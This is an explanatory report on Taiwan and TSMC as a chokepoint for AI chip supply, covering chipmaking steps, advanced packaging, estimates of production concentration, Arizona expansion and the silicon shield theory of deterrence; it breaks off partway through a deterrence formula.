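# Taiwan and TSMC as an exposed chokepoint for advanced AI chips

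## How AI chips are made and why Taiwan matters

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), based in Hsinchu in northern Taiwan, is the largest foundry, a company that makes computer chips for other firms. It sells no chips under its own name, but manufactures designs from companies such as Nvidia, Apple and AMD in factories called fabs. Its customers include nearly every firm that designs AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run AI models. Most of the fabs that can make those chips are in Taiwan, a self-governing island of about 23 million people that the People's Republic of China claims as its territory. A Chinese attack or blockade could cut off most of the world's supply of new AI accelerators, and many plans for governing AI assume that supply will continue.

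### Design and fabrication

Nvidia's engineers, many of them in California, describe the logic of its current accelerator, Rubin, in a specialised programming language, and software turns the description into a layout of many billions of transistors. The main suppliers of this software are Cadence and Synopsys, both American, and the German company Siemens. Their tools also simulate the chip so that designers can find faults before production, as Wccftech's *Demystifying the AI chip supply chain* explains. The US government can disrupt chip design in other countries by restricting sales of this software, as it did for some weeks in mid-2025, when it required a licence for sales to China.

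Nvidia owns no chip factories, known as fabs. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names TSMC and Samsung as foundries that produce its wafers, and TSMC makes its data-center GPUs. A wafer is a disc of very pure silicon, 30 centimeters across. The fab coats it with a light-sensitive film, projects a pattern onto the film, etches the exposed or unexposed parts, adds new material and repeats the process. An advanced chip needs dozens of layers and more than a thousand operations, so a wafer spends about three months in the fab. The finished wafer holds a grid of identical rectangles called dies.

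More governments can interfere with this step than with any other. Taiwan can restrict TSMC's exports. The United States can bar TSMC from supplying certain customers because its fabs use American tools and software. The Netherlands controls exports of the most important machine. China has no comparable legal power, but it could use its missiles and navy against Taiwan.

Manufacturers group their processes into generations with names such as 7 nm, 5 nm and 3 nm. The names once referred to a measurable length on the chip, but they are now only labels. Each new generation fits more transistors in the same area and uses less energy per operation, which matters a great deal to data center owners with a fixed supply of power. Klingler-Vidra (2026), in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, puts the difference between 7 nm and 2 nm at 45 percent more performance with 75 percent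 less power. That is probably too generous, because when IBM announced a 2 nm test chip in 2021, it gave the same figures as alternatives, either 45 percent more performance or 75 percent less power. TSMC now produces at 2 nm, while the AI accelerators of 2024 and 2025 used its 5 nm and 3 nm families, according to the *AI chip components documentation* from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI.

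Smaller features need light of a shorter wavelength. The finest repeating pattern that a machine can print in one exposure follows a simple rule:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength, and NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. The factor k₁ covers everything else about the process and cannot fall below 0.25. The older machines use deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometers with an NA of 1.35, which gives a minimum half-pitch of about 36 nanometers. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light of 13.5 nanometers, and with an NA of 0.33 the minimum drops to about 10 nanometers.

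Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light is hard to make and even harder to steer. An EUV machine fires a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, turning each droplet into a plasma that emits the light. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to steer it with mirrors in a vacuum. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and the Dutch government has not let it ship them to China. A fab can do without EUV up to a point by splitting one layer's pattern over several exposures, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, has made 7 nm chips for Huawei this way. But each added exposure takes time, introduces new defects, and has to line up with the last one to within a few nanometers.

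Whether a fab makes money depends on its yield, the share of dies that work. In the simplest model, yield equals e^(−A×D), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, a phone chip of one square centimeter yields about 90 percent, while a die of eight square centimeters, roughly the size of the processor in Nvidia's H100, yields 45 percent. If the defect density doubles, the phone chip's yield falls to 82 percent and the larger die's to 20 percent. Real accelerators do better than this because designers include spare units and sell chips with the faulty ones switched off. Still, a fab good enough for phone chips may be a poor place to make AI accelerators. Even the leading companies have problems with yield. According to Nvidia's annual report, low-yielding material for Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, reduced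 its profit margins in mid-2024.

Engineers reduce defects by running many wafers and tracing each fault back through those thousand operations. What they learn is held in machine settings, suppliers' practices and their own memories, and very little of it comes with the equipment. Samsung started using EUV machines at about the same time as TSMC, then struggled with its yields for years. TSMC itself could not easily repeat its success abroad. Klingler-Vidra recounts that it had difficulty hiring for its Arizona site and flew in thousands of workers from Taiwan to train the local staff. Customers cannot switch foundries quickly either, because each foundry has its own design rules and a chip laid out for one needs substantial rework for another.

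### Memory, packaging and assembly

A processor running a large AI model can spend much of its time waiting for data, so designers place memory as close to it as they can. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies with vertical wires running through them. Each Rubin processor has eight stacks of HBM4, the latest kind, according to *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (Park [박], 2026). Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's HBM. The American company Micron makes most of the rest and has large memory fabs in Taiwan and Japan. South Korea's part of the chain partly depends on Taiwan, because SK Hynix has TSMC make the logic die at the base of its HBM4 stacks. The South Korean government could withhold HBM from a buyer. The United States extended its own export controls on China to HBM in December 2024.

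Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit. TSMC's main method for AI accelerators is CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip components explorer*, the processor die and the HBM stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon whose fine wiring carries far more connections than an ordinary circuit board could. The interposer sits on a substrate, which links the package to the rest of the server.

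Packaging used to be a low-cost part of chipmaking. Epoch AI reports that it became the main bottleneck for AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025, and estimates that four designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025. Packaging also limits how much a new fab elsewhere can improve security of supply, because closing Taiwan's airports would still stop any chips that have to be flown there for packaging. In July 2026, TSMC's Arizona plant produced some of the first American-made GB300 GPUs, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Saleem (2026), in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*, reported that they still had to be flown to Taiwan for packaging.

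Nvidia is paying to expand this part of the supply chain. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) reported billion-dollar deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts, with the new capacity due in 2027 and 2028. *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners to Support AI Infrastructure Buildout*, a November press release published by TechPowerUp, lists Amkor among the partners. Amkor is an American packaging company that is building a plant in Arizona.

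Contractors, many of them Taiwanese, test the dies before packaging and the finished units afterward. Other contractors, chiefly Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Wistron, build the units into servers and racks. One Vera Rubin rack is the size of a large refrigerator and holds 72 GPUs and 36 general-purpose processors. Assembly has moved more easily than any earlier step in production. Takahashi (2026), in *Nvidia touts data center contributions to the economy*, reported that Foxconn will build nearly 500 of these racks a month in Houston, and Park puts Nvidia's total shipments at just over 1,000 a month. A government could use customs rules or tariffs to halt output at an assembly plant in its country, but the work could move to a plant elsewhere. The Houston assembly lines still need packaged chips from Taiwan.

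### How Taiwan came to make the world's chips

Taiwan's government chose this industry deliberately. Klingler-Vidra writes that in the 1970s officials such as Kwoh-Ting Li, the minister of economic affairs, judged that the island had neither the money nor the skills to compete with American and Japanese firms in every area of electronics, and they settled on precision manufacturing. A state laboratory, the Industrial Technology Research Institute, licensed chipmaking technology from the American company RCA and sent engineers there to train. The demonstration factory they built in Taiwan soon had better yields than RCA's.

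Morris Chang, who had spent decades at Texas Instruments, founded TSMC in 1987. Taiwan's government put up nearly half of the capital. The Dutch electronics company Philips took a little over a quarter and supplied technology and patents. Intel and Texas Instruments turned Chang down. The government then pressed some of the island's richest families to invest.

Most chip companies at the time designed and made their own products. Chang proposed a pure-play foundry, a factory that would make only other companies' designs. Customers could hand over their designs without helping a competitor, and a start-up such as Nvidia (founded in 1993) could sell chips without raising the money to build a fab. Orders from many customers kept the fabs full, which gave engineers more wafers to learn from, and the profits paid for the next generation of technology. As each generation cost more, rivals gave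 up. GlobalFoundries, once the second-largest foundry, abandoned its 7 nm process in 2018, which left TSMC, Samsung and Intel at the leading edge.

According to Klingler-Vidra, TSMC now makes more than 90 percent of the most advanced chips, though such shares depend heavily on how "advanced" is defined. The company has little spare capacity. In June 2026 its chairman, C.C. Wei, told reporters that customers wanted more than it could supply, and *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) links the shortage to demand for AI chips. Wei also dismissed the idea that South Korea would take over Taiwan's role. He has an obvious interest in that view, but the record of the other foundries gives it some support.

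### Taiwan's position

Taiwan's government descends from the Republic of China, which lost the Chinese civil war to the Communists and retreated to the island in 1949. The People's Republic of China has never ruled Taiwan but regards it as a province. It says it would prefer peaceful unification but has never renounced the use of force. A 2005 Chinese law authorises "non-peaceful means" if Taiwan secedes or if Beijing concludes that peaceful unification has become impossible.

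The United States moved its diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing in 1979. It acknowledges the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China but does not endorse it. In the same year Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, under which the United States sells Taiwan defensive weapons and maintains its own capacity to resist an attack on the island. The act does not require the United States to fight, and successive administrations have declined to say whether they would, a policy known as strategic ambiguity. The policy is meant to deter both a Chinese attack and a Taiwanese declaration of independence by leaving both governments unsure whether the United States would intervene. President Biden said several times that American forces would defend Taiwan, and each time his staff said the policy had not changed.

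Taiwan's geography makes it easy to threaten. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest, and the main science parks and ports lie along the island's western side, facing China. Taiwan also imports more than 95 percent of its energy. Much of its electricity comes from natural gas that arrives by tanker, and the island can store only a couple of weeks' worth. TSMC alone used about 7 percent of Taiwan's electricity in 2022. Finished chips leave by air, but a hostile navy could still stop the fabs by blocking fuel shipments.

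### Chips as a lever on AI

Compute governance is the attempt to steer who can build powerful AI, and on what terms, by monitoring or restricting the hardware that provides processing power, or compute. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and hard to trace, but AI accelerators are physical objects that regulators can count and customs officers can hold at a border. Large collections of them also need buildings with a conspicuous supply of power. Their production passes through several chokepoints, steps that few actors control and that others cannot soon replace, so a government that wants to track or withhold accelerators needs to deal with only a handful of companies. Compute governance has known weaknesses, since smugglers can move chips in small lots and better algorithms do more with the same hardware. It also depends on allied control, the ability of the United States and its partners,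 including Taiwan, to decide who gets advanced chips.

Arguments about Taiwan often confuse three different powers: having chips, being able to make them, and being able to deny them to others. The United Arab Emirates has bought many accelerators but cannot make any. Taiwan makes most of the world's supply and runs only a small share of it. The Netherlands produces no leading-edge processors, but its export licensing of EUV machines holds back every advanced fab in China.

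The United States has tried to deny China advanced chips, with mixed results. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export Nvidia's H20 accelerator to China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in a single quarter as a result, according to its annual report. In February 2026 Washington licensed small shipments of a better chip, the H200, but when the report appeared Nvidia had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would let them in. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 under American rules, but four years later it had to tell the US Commerce Department that one of its advanced chips had apparently reached Huawei through another company. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) argues that control of such bottlenecks may give states and companies a structural power that does not come directly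 from military strength. Taiwan could still lose that power if another state used military force against it.

A blockade of Taiwan would stop production for everyone who buys chips there, especially American companies. The accelerators already in data centers would keep running, and whoever had the most when the blockade began would still have the most a month later. Export licences for new Taiwanese chips would have little effect, because there would be few chips left to license. If the fabs were destroyed, neither China nor the United States could use them.

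## Production data: how concentrated chipmaking is and how fast it is spreading

Published estimates of Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking range from 62 to 99 percent, mostly because some sources count factories on the island, some count TSMC's production wherever it takes place, and others count money. The consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), an American trade body, published the oldest of the common figures in 2021. The best-documented recent figure comes from Bloomberg Economics. Others have circulated for so long that they can no longer be traced to a source.

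### Five figures and what they count

| Figure | What it counts | Out of | Date | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 percent | Capacity in Taiwan | World capacity for logic chips below 10 nm | 2019 | BCG and SIA |
| "Over 90 percent" | TSMC's output in some versions, Taiwan's in others | "The most advanced chips", seldom defined | Seldom given | Seldom given |
| 99 percent | AI accelerators made by TSMC | All AI accelerators, apparently without China's own | Seldom given | Seldom given |
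| 62 percent | Capacity in Taiwan, all companies | World capacity for cutting-edge logic chips | 2024 | Bloomberg Economics, drawing partly on BCG and SIA |
| About 70 percent | TSMC's revenue, all processes and countries | Revenue of all foundries | 2025 | Bloomberg Economics |

In 2019, only TSMC and Samsung made logic chips below 10 nm, with 92 percent of capacity in Taiwan and 8 percent in South Korea. Those shares are now out of date, since a 2024 update from BCG and the SIA put Taiwan at 69 percent and South Korea at 31 percent in 2022. Samsung's new production lines probably explain most of the change.

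The figure "over 90 percent" is probably the same number repeated without its date. NPR's *As political winds shift, top chipmaker TSMC looks beyond Taiwan* (December 2025) attributes it to "some estimates" and applies it to TSMC. *All-In on AI* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reports that about 90 percent of the advanced logic chips that AI needs are made in Taiwan. The distinction between company and island hardly mattered until late 2024, when TSMC began making 4 nm chips in Arizona. TSMC's share and Taiwan's share have since begun to diverge.

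The 62 percent figure measures capacity, the number of wafers that fabs could process, regardless of who orders them. It therefore counts a Samsung line in South Korea the same as a TSMC line in Tainan, although the main designers of AI accelerators use the TSMC line and avoid the Samsung one. Bloomberg Economics used the figure to model what a war would cost the whole economy, including phones, computers and cars. It suits that purpose but is too low for AI.

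The 70 percent figure agrees with the quarterly rankings of the market-research firm TrendForce. It excludes the processors that Intel makes for itself and includes much production that has little to do with AI. In TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, 21 percent of wafer revenue was still attributed to processes older than 7 nm, according to 张 (Zhang) in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of the call. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, separately told NPR that 70 percent of the company's revenue comes from the United States, but that figure describes where its customers are, not where it makes the chips.

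The 99 percent figure comes closest to measuring what matters, but it has the weakest sourcing. TSMC makes the leading accelerators of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and Haver Analytics' *From Foundries to Fortunes* (2026) repeats a November 2025 report that Nvidia buys all of its top GPUs from TSMC. The figure cannot be TSMC's share of all the world's accelerators, because SMIC makes hundreds of thousands a year for Huawei in China. It can only be right for accelerators designed outside China, and it again measures TSMC's share rather than Taiwan's.

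A better measure of AI's exposure is the share of new accelerators that need Taiwan for at least one production step. Outside China, that share is still close to 100 percent because of packaging.

### Packaging and the trip from Arizona

Figures for packaging can also mislead. BCG and the SIA put about 28 percent of the world's assembly, testing and packaging capacity in Taiwan in 2022, slightly less than in China. Nearly all of that capacity handles ordinary chips, which need no interposer or stacked memory. Haver Analytics puts packaging at about 7 percent of the output of Taiwan's chip industry, a figure that probably excludes TSMC's own packaging. Epoch AI estimates that four designers used over 90 percent of CoWoS capacity in 2025, which measures concentration among customers rather than location.

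Taiwan probably has well above 90 percent of the world's capacity for CoWoS and close equivalents, though the exact number depends on which rival methods one includes. In December 2026 TSMC had no such plant running outside Taiwan, and ASE, the main contractor that takes its overflow, is Taiwanese too. Amkor and Samsung in South Korea and Intel in New Mexico can do similar work by other methods, but they package few of the leading AI accelerators. Taiwan's share may not fall soon, because TSMC is still expanding there. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how the company is turning sugarcane fields in Chiayi county into one of the largest advanced packaging bases in the world.

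TSMC's fab in Phoenix, Arizona, can make Nvidia's dies, but its wafers have had to go to Taiwan, where TSMC has the machines and staff to join the dies to their memory. *TSMC Risk*, an essay in Ben Thompson's technology business newsletter Stratechery, notes that Arizona's chips also go to Taiwan for testing. TSMC probably had a sound commercial reason for building the fab before a packaging line, since packaging needs a large and steady flow of wafers that a single fab also making phone chips could not supply.

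The planned American packaging plants are due to open in about 2028, but could be delayed. Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026) reported in January that TSMC's two planned packaging plants in Phoenix would begin operating by 2028. Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026) confirmed that TSMC started early construction of the first only in April. In December the company still had not given an opening date or specified which chips the plant would handle, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Amkor said in October 2025 that its plant in nearby Peoria would start production in early 2028. Large-scale production of accelerators made and packaged entirely in Arizona could therefore begin in 2028 at the earliest, and 2029 looks like a safer estimate.

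### What is running, under construction and promised

TSMC's plan for Arizona began in 2020 as a single $12 billion fab. It grew to $165 billion by March 2025, and in July 2026 the company added another $100 billion. At the groundbreaking for the fifth fab on December 4, President Trump put the total at $365 billion, but he had counted the July addition twice. TSMC told Reuters that the figure was still $265 billion (Coglianese, 2026, *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory*).

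Most of that money has not yet produced a factory. Chen (2026), in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*, gives the planned dates for moving machines into each building, which are a better sign of progress than ceremonies.

| TSMC site | Process | State in late 2026 | Volume production | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | Running | Since late 2024 | GeekRadar |
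| Arizona, second fab | 3 nm | Building complete, machines going in | Third quarter of 2027 | 张 |
| Arizona, third fab | 2 nm and A16, its successor | Under construction, machines from September 2027 | By the end of the decade | Chen, GeekRadar |
| Arizona, fourth fab | Not announced | Early construction | No date | Phoenix Business Journal |
| Arizona, fifth fab | Not announced | Ground broken December 4 | No date | GeekRadar |
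| Arizona, first packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction | Reportedly 2028 | Electronics360 |
| Kumamoto (Japan), second fab | 3 nm | Planned for 3 nm since early 2026 | 2028 | 张 |

TSMC also plans a sixth Arizona fab, a second packaging plant and further plants funded by July's additional $100 billion investment. Official counts of those further plants differ. The Arizona Commerce Authority expects four more fabs, for a total of ten fabs and two packaging plants, according to its *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026). In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the chairman, C.C. Wei, told an analyst there would probably be four or more additional plants, counting fabs and packaging together, on a schedule that depends on the market. If Wei is right, some of the new fabs the Authority expects will be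 packaging plants instead, which would do more for American security of supply.

The quality of the Arizona chips no longer seems to be a problem. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment in Arizona* describes the first fab's yields as comparable to those in Taiwan. Volume is harder to establish, because TSMC's own page on the site gives only "tens of thousands" of wafers a month for the whole campus. The company announced 20,000 a month for the first fab in 2020, and 50,000 a month (600,000 a year) for the first two together in 2022. GeekRadar reports that Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the fab in 2026. If the average chip measures between half a square centimeter and one square centimeter, that order takes about 7,000 to 14,000 wafers a month. So 20,000 is plausible for the first fab, and chips for phones and watches may well take up half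 of that.

In Japan, TSMC's first Kumamoto fab has been running since late 2024, but it makes older kinds of chips, such as image sensors, and does not add to the supply of AI accelerators. The company's joint plant in Dresden will serve carmakers and industry. Of these three plants, only the second Kumamoto fab matters for AI, because TSMC decided in early 2026 to equip it for 3 nm production.

Samsung has been building a fab in Taylor, Texas, since 2022. It planned to make 4 nm chips there from 2024, but delayed production and switched to 2 nm. In July 2025 Tesla gave the plant its first large order, worth $16.5 billion and running to 2033, for chips that will go into cars and robots as well as data centers. At the end of 2025 Samsung was still fitting out the building and aimed to start production in 2026. Intel is further along. Its new Arizona fab began volume production in late 2025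 on its 18A process, which competes with TSMC's 2 nm, though almost all of the output has been Intel's own processors. Intel's larger project in Ohio has been delayed to 2030 or later.

Both companies have the machines but lack the customers. Stratechery argues that designers stay with TSMC because a failed switch could make them miss a whole product generation. It also thinks that fear of war will not change their minds, since companies rarely pay to insure against an event that may never come. The shortage might change their minds, because they lose a sale now for every chip TSMC cannot supply. They could start with packaging. TSMC seems relaxed about rivals such as Intel packaging its dies. Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a summary of the July call, reports the company's view that packaging capacity is still short and that additional suppliers help it sell more wafers.

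### Why the newest process stays in Taiwan

TSMC started 3 nm production in Taiwan at the end of 2022 and will start it in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, nearly five years later. It started 2 nm volume production in Taiwan in the fourth quarter of 2025, and Arizona will follow about four years later if the third fab there opens on time.

The company presents this lag as an engineering matter. Wei told analysts in April that TSMC reserves land in Taiwan for its newest process because production and research staff have to work closely together, according to TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Taiwan's government also restricts what chipmakers can move. In 2025 the legislature strengthened the government's power to block investments abroad that would harm national security. Late that year officials described an "N-2" policy, under which a chipmaker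 may take abroad only processes two generations behind its best at home. They had earlier described a gap of one generation. TSMC's own practice also keeps its newest process in Taiwan, so it is hard to tell whether the rule has yet stopped anything.

It may do so with A14, the generation after 2 nm, which TSMC plans to produce in Taiwan from 2028. AMD says it will use A14 in Arizona, according to GeekRadar, but neither AMD nor TSMC has given a date. On a strict reading of N-2, Phoenix would have to wait to make A14 until Taiwan had two newer generations, probably well into the 2030s.

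The rule restricts AI accelerators less than it seems to, because their designers usually choose a process one generation behind the newest. Large dies need a mature process with few defects. A 3 nm fab in Arizona would suit Nvidia's current generation, Rubin. By the time the fab reaches full output, though, Nvidia will be moving on to Rubin's successors, some of which will need a process that only Taiwan can supply in quantity.

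### Why new capacity takes years

In January 2026 TSMC announced capital spending of $52-56 billion for the year, up from $41 billion in 2025. Stratechery quotes Wei telling analysts that a new fab takes two to three years to build, so the spending would add almost nothing to supply in 2026 and only a little in 2027. It was mainly for capacity in 2028 and 2029. He also admitted he was nervous about building too much, because a foundry still has to pay for empty fabs.

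The second Arizona fab shows why new fabs take years to start production. TSMC finished the structure in 2025 and is now installing machines, after more than a year of further work on the building. Engineers then have to tune each machine and run test wafers until the yield is acceptable, and customers have to check their own designs on the new line. Only then can TSMC start the first saleable wafers, which take three months to make. Strong demand can shorten the process somewhat. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reported in January that TSMC had moved the start of mass production from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers pressed for it. Even with such pressure, the fifth fab, which is still being excavated, could not produce chips before about 2029.

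In July, TSMC raised its budget to $60-64 billion, with 70 to 80 percent for advanced processes and 10 to 20 percent for packaging, testing and related work. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported no change in October. The company had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, so it needs a record fourth quarter to reach even $60 billion. This spending will not relieve the shortage quickly. TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to Park Ji-eun's *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026).

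Where TSMC invests matters more for Taiwan's exposure. Wei said in October that TSMC would build 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next several years and five or six abroad. That would put about 70 percent of the new plants in Taiwan, and Arizona's output will mostly add to Taiwan's rather than replace it. TSMC has financial reasons to keep that balance. It expects its foreign fabs to reduce its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the coming years, and Haver Analytics estimates that even a fab for older chips costs up to 35 percent more to run in the United States than in Taiwan.

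BCG and the SIA forecast in 2024 that by 2032 the United States would have 28 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity below 10 nm and Taiwan 47 percent. TSMC has since added $200 billion to its planned US investment, which makes the US forecast more plausible. It has also expanded in Taiwan much faster than expected in 2024, so the forecast for Taiwan may be too low.

### The 2026 trade agreement

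To speed up the move, the United States reached a trade agreement with Taiwan in January 2026 that offers Taiwanese chip companies tariff relief in return for investment. While a company is building a fab in the United States, it may import up to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without paying the special duties on semiconductors. Once the plant is running, the limit falls to 1.5 times. This rewards companies for starting construction and gives them some reason to finish, but it doesn't specify a process generation or set a deadline.

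The agreement also contains two sums of $250 billion. The first is direct investment in the United States by Taiwanese companies. The Stimson Center describes the second as credit that Taiwan's government will provide to those companies, while the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) describes it as additional investment in the rest of the supply chain. The difference matters because credit pays for a factory only if a company borrows it. Some coverage has added the two sums and reported $500 billion of new plants, which would count much of the same construction twice.

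American officials also speak of a 40 percent target, but, as with the concentration figures, sources differ on what the percentage measures. *All-In on AI* describes it as 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips, to be met from domestic production by the end of Trump's term in January 2029. Another Stimson Center commentary describes a demand to move 40 percent of chip manufacturing to the United States by 2028. Taiwan's government has called moving 40 percent of its capacity impossible, and TSMC's capacity figures support that view. TSMC could process about 17 million wafers a year in 2024, counting all processes. The first two Arizona fabs, the only ones likely to be in volume production by January 2029, would process 600,000 a year, or less than 4 percent of that total. Their share of advanced capacity alone would be several times higher, but still far below 40 percent. Meeting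 40 percent of American demand is a more realistic goal, but the chips would also have to be packaged in America to help much in a crisis. Many Taiwanese worry that even partial success would weaken the silicon shield.

### How many accelerators could the world make without Taiwan?

Suppose that Taiwan's fabs and packaging plants stopped and everything elsewhere kept working. The number of accelerators the rest of the world could finish in a year would be the smallest of three quantities:

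accelerators = the smallest of (12 × W × 22), (12 × P × 15) and (H / 8)

W is the number of wafers a month that fabs outside Taiwan could devote to accelerators, P is the number of interposer wafers a month that plants outside Taiwan could package, and H is the year's supply of HBM stacks. The other numbers are for a large accelerator similar to Nvidia's recent ones, with two processor dies of eight square centimeters each and eight stacks of memory. About 64 such dies fit on a wafer. If 70 percent are usable, including some with faulty parts switched off, one wafer supplies enough dies for 22 accelerators. An interposer for two dies and their memory measures about 25 square centimeters, and about 15 fit on a wafer.

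The estimate for 2026 includes half of the 20,000 wafers a month that TSMC announced for its first Arizona fab, since Apple uses much of the rest, so W = 10,000. TSMC has no CoWoS plant outside Taiwan, so the packaging capacity P for accelerators in their present form is zero, and so is the total. Under a more generous assumption, Amkor, Samsung and Intel could adapt existing lines to handle a combined 3,000 interposer wafers a month.

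The 2029 estimate uses 25,000 wafers a month, half of the 50,000 that TSMC announced for its first two Arizona fabs. TSMC and Amkor have not announced monthly packaging capacities for Arizona, so the estimate adds a guess of 10,000 interposer wafers between them to the 3,000 elsewhere. This guess allows for plants that opened in 2028 and are still increasing their output.

| | 2026 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|
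| Wafers a month for accelerators (W) | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| Accelerators a year from those wafers | 2.6 million | 6.6 million |
| Interposer wafers a month (P) | 0 to 3,000 | 13,000 |
| Accelerators a year from that packaging | 0 to 540,000 | 2.3 million |
| **Finished accelerators a year** | **0 to 540,000** | **2.3 million** |

Packaging capacity limits the total in both years. In 2026 at least four-fifths of the dies that Arizona could make would go into storage, and a second fab would only increase the number stored. In 2029 packaging all the dies from the two Arizona fabs would take about 37,000 interposer wafers a month, nearly three times the assumed capacity. If the Arizona packaging plants were two years late, the 2029 total would fall back to about 540,000, however many fabs TSMC had opened by then.

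Analysts put TSMC's CoWoS capacity at about 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, enough for 13.5 million accelerators of this size a year. The generous estimate for 2026 is 4 percent of that, and the estimate for 2029 is 17 percent. Taiwan's capacity will have grown a great deal by 2029, so the share of supply that could survive without Taiwan will be smaller than 17 percent.

The estimate leaves out Samsung's and Intel's fabs and the second Kumamoto fab. Including them could raise W, but the total would not change until packaging capacity caught up. A memory shortage could lower the total. Reaching the 2029 figure would take about 19 million HBM stacks, which South Korean factories could probably supply in normal times, but SK Hynix's HBM4 needs base dies from TSMC. If TSMC makes those only in Taiwan, buyers would depend on Samsung, which makes its own base dies, and on whatever Micron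 could produce without its Taiwanese fabs.

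## Deterrence theory and past crises: does the silicon shield work?

The silicon shield is the claim that Taiwan's chip industry deters a Chinese attack or makes foreign help more likely. Craig Addison, a journalist in Hong Kong, popularized the term with a newspaper article in September 2000 and a book the next year. Taiwanese politicians adopted the idea, and Tsai Ing-wen's government came to regard the industry as a "divine mountain that guards the nation". The absence of a Chinese invasion since the article appeared is weak evidence for the shield, because China had not invaded in the previous fifty years either.

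### Addison's two claims

Addison (2000), in *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China*, wrote about computer hardware in general. Taiwan was then its third-largest producer, and companies such as Acer, Quanta and TSMC supplied IBM, Dell and Cisco. He argued that an attack would wipe trillions of dollars off the value of technology companies in the United States, Japan and Europe. Because of this, he expected China to hold back and thought the United States would very probably intervene if China attacked.

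The claim that Taiwan's chips restrain China has changed since 2000. Addison thought that President Jiang Zemin, an engineer and former electronics minister, would understand how much damage the loss of a single fab could do to the world's computer industry. Addison wrote almost nothing about China's own need for chips, which became the usual basis for the argument later, as Chinese factories grew into the world's largest chip buyers. By 2021 China was importing over $100 billion worth of chips a year from Taiwan.

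To support the intervention claim, Addison compared Taiwan to Kuwait, which an American-led coalition freed from Iraq in 1991, in his view mainly to protect the oil supply. The comparison is weak. Iraq, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons. Its retreating army set fire to more than 600 oil wells, but engineers had put out the last fire by November 1991, whereas a wrecked fab would take years to replace.

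Addison (2001) repeated the case in the *Taipei Times* and called Taiwan's role in the digital economy an effective defence. Within a few years, Taiwanese companies had moved most of their computer assembly to mainland China, where it did not protect Taiwan, leaving only chips from the shield he described.

### Five crises in the Taiwan Strait

Addison also cited the 1996 crisis, when the United States sent two carrier groups to the area after Chinese missile tests. He read the deployment as a warning against any disruption of Taiwan's exports, but offered no evidence that exports had influenced the decision. The other crises make his reading doubtful.

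| Crisis | Chipmaking in Taiwan | What China did | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | None | Prepared an invasion | Sent the Seventh Fleet into the strait |
| 1954–55 | None | Shelled islands near its coast that Taiwan held, and captured some | Signed a defence treaty with Taiwan |
| 1958 | None | Shelled the islands again | Escorted Taiwan's supply ships |
| 1995–96 | Growing, but behind the leading edge | Fired missiles into nearby waters | Sent two carrier groups |
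| 2022 | Most of the world's leading-edge logic chips | Fired missiles and rehearsed a blockade | Kept a carrier in the region, later sent two cruisers through the strait |

American forces helped Taiwan three times before it had a chip industry. In 2022, when the world depended on Taiwanese chips more than ever, Washington reacted more cautiously than in 1996. The military balance probably explains the difference. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021) argues that the carriers Washington sent in 1996 succeeded in the short term but convinced China's leaders to invest heavily in anti-ship missiles. China did not attempt an invasion in any of the five crises, so none of them tested the silicon shield directly.

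### When chips could tip the decision

A simple inequality shows how much work the chips would have to do. A Chinese government that weighs costs and benefits attacks if

p × V − C − L > W

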